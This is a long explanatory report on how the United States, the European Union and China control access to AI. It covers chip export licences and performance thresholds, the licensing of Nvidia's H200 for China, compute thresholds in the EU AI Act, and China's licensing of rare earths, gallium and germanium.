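# How the United States, the European Union and China govern access to AI

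## What governments control when they control access to AI

Governments control access to artificial intelligence (AI) by deciding who may obtain the equipment it runs on, who may hold a finished model, who may use one over the internet and who may sell one to the public. The United States relies on export controls, the European Union on duties for companies that sell in its market, and China on domestic supply and on requiring state permission to send technology and data abroad. In June 2026, the US government ordered the company Anthropic to cut foreign users off from two of its models. In August, the EU began enforcing its rules for makers of general-purpose models, and in October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

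### What has to be in place

Someone who types a question into a chatbot depends on a long supply chain, which analysts call the AI "stack". *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes it layer by layer. The bottom layer is minerals. Chinese plants refine about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that the electronics industry needs, so most ore mined elsewhere also passes through China. In the next layer, the Dutch firm ASML makes almost all the machines that print circuits onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures an estimated 92 percent of the most advanced chips, based on 2021 data.

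AI chips go into data centres. About three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, 15 percent in China and 5 percent in the EU. Private companies held 80 percent of global capacity in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019, so rules about data centres mostly govern what a few firms may do with their own property.

With enough chips and data, a developer can train a model. Training produces the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that anyone who has them can use to run the model on suitable hardware. The developer may also need permission to sell the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company takes on duties under the EU's AI Act when it first makes a model available in the EU in the course of business, even if it does so for free.

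A government can block access or set terms at each of these points, but it needs different tools to do so. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they cannot stop a foreign customer from logging in to a data centre full of the same chips. People are even harder to control. Späth cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 researchers can build the most advanced models, and points out that no state can stockpile them.

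### Open weights and hosted models

A developer can give other people access to a model in two ways. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model *open-weight*. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), making the model *hosted*.

The main difference for a government is whether it can withdraw access after a model is released. *Who Governs the Machine?*, written by Fried for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the June order against Anthropic, which covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions some weeks later. Such an order could not have worked on weights that people had already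 downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of later models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

China's October proposal likewise covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore keep selling to foreign users while the state monitors the model files that leave the country.

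How much a government gains by withholding a hosted model depends on what models others release openly. Späth estimates that open models catch up with the best closed ones in three to six months. If that holds, cutting a country off from the best American models sets it back by months, as long as someone keeps publishing weights. Späth describes this as a pattern of recent years and warns that it could end.

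### How laws measure a model

Lawmakers who want to single out powerful models need a measure they can apply before anyone has used the model. Several laws use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose large-scale risks once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

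The usual estimate is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (individual weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, so N includes only the parameters in that part.

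*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 405 billion gives a training set of roughly 16 trillion tokens. The compute figure can be checked by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they actually reach, usually 20 to 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, they would need about 70 days, which is normal for a large training run.

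Training compute has advantages for regulators. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly catches rich companies. It is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama. A late stage of training on preferred answers used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around one eighty-thousandth of the compute in the original run, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The overall gain is small, but they warn that training with this little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including dangerous ones. Newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, and continually updating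 those thresholds.

### Licences and their reach

An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so an export control need not be a ban. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's. BIS normally writes rules for a whole class of goods, but it can also notify one company by letter that it needs a licence for specified exports. Exporters call this an *is-informed letter*.

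If an American firm shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own offices, US law treats this as an export, called a *deemed export*, even though the technology hasn't crossed a border. This is about as close as export law comes to controlling talent. The order against Anthropic had a similar effect, since it covered the company's own non-citizen employees.

*Extraterritorial* rules bind people outside the country that makes them. American export law has long applied to foreign-made products that contain American components. A "de minimis" rule sets the share of American content below which such a product escapes US control, and Späth reports that the US government cut that share to zero to control exports of older lithography machines to China. The threat is credible because ASML's machines need American parts. *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (Huq, 2025) describes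 a case outside export law in which the Commerce Department got TSMC to hand over information about its customers in 2021, because the company could not do without American suppliers, patents and buyers.

The EU has leverage over foreign companies because they want to sell to Europeans, and that leverage shrinks if sellers decide the market is not worth the trouble. The United States, which gets its leverage from supplying parts, also loses it as other countries learn to replace them.

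### Three logics

Three broad approaches run through these rules.

*Strategic access* means deciding which countries, firms or people may obtain AI, for reasons of national security and advantage. The United States emphasises this kind of control, with export licences as its main instrument and BIS as its main agency. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. According to Fried, the US government has come to see the most advanced models much as it sees advanced chips, as assets whose spread it has to manage.

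The EU emphasizes *market accountability*. Anyone may sell AI there, but sellers take on legal duties and face inspection and fines. The EU aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while keeping one set of rules across the single market. Its main instrument is the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products.

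China prioritizes *technological sovereignty*, the ability to build, run and direct AI without depending on foreign permission. It pursues this mainly by supporting domestic suppliers and requiring state approval for sensitive transfers. For example, Späth reports that since late 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment domestically. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue the catalogue of technologies that require export approval, and the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees AI services for the public.

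Other countries mean something more modest by "sovereignty." *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, suggests "AI agency" as a better name for their goal, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its national interests. It predicts that such countries will combine assured access to foreign models and chips with some capacity of their own, in case that access fails.

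These are analysts' labels, and other analysts classify the three systems differently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, law professor Anu Bradford calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese state-driven and the European rights-driven. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at which terms cluster together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that all three use the word "safety" but are regulating different things. However, their American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, so part of the contrast reflects a policy no longer in force.

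The instruments themselves are more mixed than any set of labels:

| Control point | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip materials and machines | Export licences; de minimis rule | Dutch export licences for lithography machines | Export licences for dual-use goods |
| Chips | Export licences; CHIPS Act subsidies | European Chips Act subsidies | Domestic-equipment quota |
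| Data centres and rented computing | Export licences | Planned Cloud and AI Development Act | Draft controls on computing-cluster technology |
| Model weights | AI Action Plan (favours open weights) | AI Act | Draft technology export catalogue |
| Hosted models | Export-control orders to single companies | AI Act | 2023 generative AI measures |
| Data | Limits on data brokers' sales to foreign adversaries | General Data Protection Regulation | Cybersecurity and personal-data laws |
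| Entry to the market | State laws, such as California's SB 53 | AI Act | Filing and labelling rules |

Every jurisdiction uses all three logics to some degree. The United States offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion to build in Arizona, which is a sovereignty policy. China's draft catalogue is an export control like those the United States uses. The EU has a chokepoint in ASML, and Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* raises the possibility that the EU could withhold lithography machines in a trade dispute with the United States, using a legal instrument it has never used before.

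### Placing the jurisdictions on a map

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), observes that all these governments have much the same goals, from preventing harm to promoting industry, but rank them differently. It classifies each government by two levers instead of by national labels. The first is direct state control over AI, which counts only where a state is both willing and able to use it. The second is the state's influence over private power, which may be concentrated in a few firms or spread across many.

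Many governments believe they now have little control over powerful firms. The EU's AI Act is an attempt to increase state control while leaving the firms powerful, whereas EU competition law tends to spread their power out. China combines strong state control with private firms that follow the state's aims. CERRE sees US federal policy moving towards the Chinese position since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats chips, data centres and models as national assets in a race. CERRE recommends moderate state control and many competing firms for the EU.

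CERRE's scheme captures a change that the label "market-driven" no longer does, and the order against Anthropic, a few weeks after the report, fits the scheme well. The second lever is less clear. China has some of the world's largest technology companies, but CERRE classifies private power there as dispersed, reasoning that firms under state direction have little power of their own. The second lever therefore partly measures state control, which the first already covers. Amazon and Microsoft, which would both be affected by the competition policy the report recommends, supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

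Huq objects more generally that Bradford's three models are hard to test, because a defender can answer any awkward case by saying that the models describe only central tendencies. Huq accepts that China's approach is distinct but thinks the contrast between America and Europe owes more to rhetoric than to policy. One of his examples is Colorado, which in 2024 passed an AI law that resembled the EU's. That example became weaker in one respect in May 2026, when Colorado dropped the law's requirements for risk management and impact assessment. But the EU agreed in the same month to postpone its own rules for high-risk systems, so the two were still moving in the same direction.

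## US licences for AI chips

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends on how fast it calculates, where it is going and who owns the company receiving it. Nearly all of these rules have affected Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running large models. The United States at first refused to license it for China, then agreed in January 2026 to do so under certain conditions. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping it there.

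### Measuring the chip

An exporter first looks the product up in the Commerce Control List, where every controlled item has a code. AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. A chip's place in 3A090 depends mainly on its *total processing performance* (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

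MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. This counts as two operations on datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score at both lengths. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one is used.

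Nvidia lists the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of two, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but that speed does not count towards the TPP under the regulation.

A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the stricter of two classes for processors. Nvidia's H200 has more than three times that TPP, while its A100, from 2020, is just above the threshold at 4,992.

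If TPP were the only test, a buyer could use many small chips that each stayed under the limit. The regulation therefore also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. The second class, 3A090.b, covers chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt from both classes if their TPP is below 4,800.

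Nvidia built a chip for China, the H20, to fit under these limits. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density about 2.9. The H20 was slow at training but good at running finished models, because it could move data in and out of memory faster than the much more powerful H100. TPP doesn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, so a low score does not guarantee that a company can export a chip without one.

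### Why a chip from Taiwan needs an American licence

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but US export law still applies to it through the *foreign direct product rule*. This rule depends on how a product is made, unlike the de minimis rule, which depends on how much American content the product contains. If a plant uses certain American technology, software or equipment to make a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, the chip is subject to US export law. Practically all advanced chip plants use such equipment.

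The harder problem is knowing what a factory is making. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs, and a customer can lie about what a design is for. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip from TSMC, which had apparently made it for another Chinese company.

BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or better is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS trusts, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, as long as the foundry itself or an approved company packages it. Most phone chips are below that limit, while an H200 has 80 billion transistors. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November,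 reduces these options for designers in countries that need a licence to buy AI chips.

### Destination and owner

US export law sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover other countries of concern, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to any of these countries, except a few that also belong to groups of close partners.

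The location of the buyer's headquarters matters as much as the delivery address. A German subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence even though a German company next door does not. Without this test, a Chinese firm could order through any foreign office. As of December 2026, the rules for an H200 work out as follows:

| Destination and buyer | Licence |
|---|---|
| Germany, German company | Not needed |
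| Malaysia, subsidiary of a US company | Not needed if the exporter reports the shipment |
| Malaysia, Malaysian company | Needed |
| United Arab Emirates, local company | Needed |
| Germany, subsidiary of a Chinese company | Needed; BIS presumes it will refuse |
| China, shipped from the United States on the January 2026 terms | Needed; BIS decides case by case |
| China, shipped from any other country | Needed; BIS presumes it will refuse |

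A separate requirement, also new in November, covers chips for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Together, these rules mean that BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai, but will apply a presumption of denial to an application to send the same chips to that company's office in Frankfurt.

### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

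The US licensing system for AI chips dates from October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers in China and chipmaking equipment. CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the controls a landmark in US-China relations in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

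The first version of the controls covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the test to rely on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also introduced the headquarters test and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries to make it harder to reroute chips to China.

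The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, went much further by requiring licences worldwide. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few limits, while China and the other embargoed countries remained barred from importing them. Every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 such chips a year didn't count towards the quota, and data-centre operators that met security standards could get more. The rule also controlled some model weights.

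Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, and for a year and a half exporters were unsure which parts still applied. In August 2026, the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website, still explained how to apply for countries with a TPP quota. The repeal removed all of the rule except a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which still covers advanced chips whatever their destination.

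### The terms for selling H200s to China

President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H20 had high memory bandwidth, which earlier chip thresholds did not limit.

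The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, barely qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s.

The exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
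- the Chinese buyer will screen its users, including those who log in remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The volume cap applies to each product separately. If American customers have received 800,000 H200s, China is allowed up to 400,000, regardless of how many faster chips American customers have since bought. The cap therefore keeps China's supply of H200s below America's but does not set a ratio between the two countries' total computing power.

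The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the US on their way to China to qualify. This allows the laboratory to test them and the government to collect a 25 percent import tariff. The government probably taxes the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips remained negligible. The first substantial deliveries came in August. Each buyer then had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

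Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was restricting imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

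US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle for those chips came from the Chinese side. The $2.4 billion in sales that quarter is hard to reconcile with a stock of 600,000 chips, because it comes to $4,000 per chip and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the stock was not part of that quarter's sales or the count is too high.

### Five more countries

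The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of *diversion*, in which someone buys chips legally and then passes them to a forbidden user. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes some sense for enforcement, since BIS can inspect and punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American firms a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

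Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule offers no country-by-country evidence of diversion. The rule also doesn't estimate how much new licences would achieve compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the rule doesn't mention. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

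Congress may tighten the controls further. In early December lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing power.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm that the trade exists but reveal only part of it. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

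The legal route that opened in 2026 could have supplied China with more chips than smuggling did. Ten buyers, each allowed up to 100,000 chips, could have received a million H200s, about seven times the median smuggling estimate for 2024. By that measure, the decision to license the H200 affected how many chips China could obtain more than even very successful policing would have.

BIS is small for this task. Its 2025 budget was about $191 million, less than a sixtieth of the reported value of Megaspeed's deals. Grunewald and Fist noted that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency relies heavily on companies to check their own customers, and since 2023 it has given them a longer list of warning signs.

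Staff also have to process licences, sometimes under pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. BIS wrote the November rule with the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also directed the work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

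### Europe's hardware control

The Netherlands controls exports of the machines that make AI chips, although Europe has no equivalent of the American licences for the chips themselves. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. They need a Dutch export licence, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and Chinese plants can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer several times, at greater cost and with more defects. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the better DUV machines in September 2023. A year later it added two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States already controlled some shipments of those two under its de minimis rule, so the Dutch decision partly moved their licensing from the US government to the Dutch government.

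The Dutch licences are national. EU law contains a common list of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but member states can add items for reasons of public security. Unlike the American rules, the Dutch rules name no target country, and the government judges each application separately. The rules are still expensive for ASML, because China provided more than a third of its sales in 2024.

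American pressure partly explains why other countries control exports of chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more of this equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions that rewarded countries such as the Netherlands and Japan for adopting similar controls. Governments that cooperated could keep making their own licensing decisions.

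### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that they gain time, because training and running advanced models takes many chips and a country with fewer of them should progress more slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* uses this reasoning to argue that H200 sales help China develop better models by giving it high-end chips it could not otherwise get.

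Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It is hard to say how much of this lag is due to the controls, because the comparison does not cover the period before them and Chinese developers had access to some good chips throughout. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which the 2022 rule had allowed.

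The lag is also an incomplete measure because it compares only the best model on each side, not how many copies each side can run. A shortage of chips directly limits the number of copies, so a Chinese company could match an American model and still be unable to offer it to as many customers.

Opponents reply that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made the same case as the opponents for years. He had an obvious interest in ending the controls, but Nvidia did lose sales in China. He said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had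 fallen from 95 percent to zero.

The H200 licences partly tested this argument. If American controls were the main reason China was turning to its own chips, relaxing them should have brought buyers back. Chinese companies did want H200s, but Beijing limited imports to reduce dependence on American technology. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022. Both facts suggest that selling more chips now would do little to slow China's shift to domestic chips. Three years of restrictions may still have encouraged this shift by convincing Beijing that it could not rely on American supply. James similarly argues that the H200 arrived too late to win back a market that domestic chips were already taking.

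The two sides may also be describing different parts of the same policy. Controls on chips create customers for Chinese manufacturers, while controls on lithography machines limit how many good chips those manufacturers can make. As long as Chinese demand exceeds what domestic plants can produce, the controls can both slow Chinese AI developers and enrich Chinese chipmakers. The balance between these effects will shift as the plants increase their output, and that increase depends more on machines from the Netherlands and Japan than on further limits on Nvidia.

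## Chinese licences for chip materials and the push for domestic chips

Dutch and American controls limit what China can buy, and China also restricts its own exports, mainly of rare earths, gallium and germanium. Chipmakers and data centres need small amounts of these metals, and Chinese refineries produce most of the supply. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, requires export licences for them but has suspended its harshest rules until January 2027. Chinese officials have also pressed companies to buy domestic AI chips instead of Nvidia's.

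### Where the materials go

An AI processor is mostly silicon. The controlled metals matter more in the equipment that makes the chip and in the hardware around it.

Chip plants use some rare earths in *sputtering targets*, plates of metal that a machine bombards with charged particles. The impact knocks atoms loose, and they settle on the silicon as a thin film. Yttrium compounds line the chambers in which plasma etches circuits. Rare earths also go into permanent magnets for the motors in chipmaking machines and for hard drives and cooling fans in data centres. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets strong when hot.

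Gallium compounds are good materials for lasers and for fast radio and power chips. Chips account for 73 percent of American gallium use, and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, lists high-performance computers among the uses. Germanium goes into the glass of optical fibre, which carries data between servers, and into a gas that some chip plants need.

In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its refining share fell to 84 percent in 2025, according to *Weekly Review 32/2026* (2026) by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT). China also produces 99 percent of the world's new gallium. It leads in germanium too, but Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, gives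 no exact share because most producers do not publish their output.

The markets for these materials are tiny. The United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, roughly the price of a few hundred H200 chips. Private companies therefore had little to gain from developing an alternative source.

### What is in force

MOFCOM has issued these controls in layers since 2023, and a suspension of one layer leaves the others in place. The law firm Pillsbury set out the position in November 2025, and MOFCOM has since moved the end dates. In early December 2026 the main controls stand as follows:

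| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals (February 2025) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
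| Licences for five more rare earths and for processing equipment and technology (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The seven rare earths are samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The October expansion followed months of tension over tariffs and chip controls, and China suspended it for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. MOFCOM then extended the suspension by only two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Unless MOFCOM acts again, the rules on foreign-made goods start on 11 January.

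The suspended gallium and germanium ban had a separate timetable, which MOFCOM also extended by two months. Under the suspended clause, quoted in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would "in principle" refuse such exports to the United States. An American buyer still needs a licence during the suspension, but MOFCOM no longer refuses by default.

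The military ban covers every dual-use product and also threatens companies in third countries that pass on Chinese goods. From January 2027, the Pentagon's sourcing rules will bar its suppliers from using Chinese magnets, so China and the United States will then both forbid this trade.

### One application, step by step

B&C Speakers, which makes concert loudspeakers near Florence, had to seek Chinese approval for its orders in 2025. Its experience appears in VAN's *China demands sensitive information for rare earth exports, companies warn* (2025), a Financial Times report republished by a Vietnamese outlet.

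A foreign buyer cannot apply for a licence itself. Its Chinese supplier first checks whether the product is on the control list. A neodymium magnet with dysprosium in it is, for instance, under MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025). The supplier then fills in an online form with the end user, destination, quantity and price. According to Canada's Trade Commissioner Service's *Navigating China's export control license application*, it must attach:

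- identity documents for its legal representative, manager and the person handling the export;
- the contract;
- a technical description or inspection report;
- a certificate stating who will use the goods and what for;
- a statement from the importer and end user that the use is not military.

MOFCOM may ask the buyer's government to certify some of these papers, and it may also ask for much more information. The loudspeaker maker B&C sent photographs and a video of its production line, information about its market, the names of its customers and some of their orders with the names blurred out. Its supply chain director said that officials would otherwise put the application aside. By June 2025 the company had approval for two orders and was waiting for a third. Such disclosures may be more sensitive for a maker of chip equipment, which would be telling a Chinese ministry who buys its machines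 while China is trying to build competing ones.

MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide after it accepts an application. The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (State Council, 2024) excludes time for expert advice and site visits from this limit, and sets no deadline for cases that go up to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhou (2026), a lawyer who advises European buyers, says that incomplete or inconsistent documents are among the most common causes of delay.

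An ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence allows repeated shipments for up to three years, and China began giving these to selected exporters after the 2025 truce, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). The buyer must not change the use or pass the goods on without permission. A buyer that does not cooperate with checks can end up on a watch list, which removes the nine-week deadline and rules out general licences. MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on this list in February 2026, including the carmaker Subaru.

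Magnets need no licence if a factory in China has built them into an electronic component. Most buyers of finished electronics therefore do not need a licence, and manufacturers have a reason to assemble their components in China.

### Chinese content in foreign goods

The controls above mostly apply to exports from China. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would also apply to exports from other countries. A German company would need MOFCOM's permission to sell a listed magnet or sputtering target to France if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. For a $10,000 part, $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium would be enough to require permission. The notice also covers listed items that foreign companies make with Chinese rare-earth technology, and Chinese items that they re-export.

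The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces the design to American law. The content test resembles the US de minimis rule, and the technology test resembles the foreign direct product rule that brings Taiwanese chips under US control. But the usual American content threshold is 25 percent, or 10 percent for countries such as Iran. The American rule also depends heavily on the product's destination, while the Chinese one would apply to exports to every country except China.

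MOFCOM would refuse most applications for military users anywhere, including European armies. It would decide case by case on materials for logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, for advanced memory chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Nearly every maker of AI processors would face this case-by-case review. The notice does not list finished chips, but it lists parts and modules that contain the magnets, and its standard declaration extends the licence requirement to other products built from them. A maker of lithography machines could not easily tell which products the rule covered.

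Enforcement would depend on declarations passed down the supply chain, with each seller telling the next buyer the share of Chinese rare earths in the goods. MOFCOM cannot search a factory in Germany, for example, but it can refuse to license further exports to it.

China suspended the content test on 7 November 2025, before its planned start on 1 December, so it has never applied. Companies still learned from it what to expect, because MOFCOM had not previously said how it would use its power over foreign-made goods (Jones Day, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, 2025).

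### Replacing Nvidia

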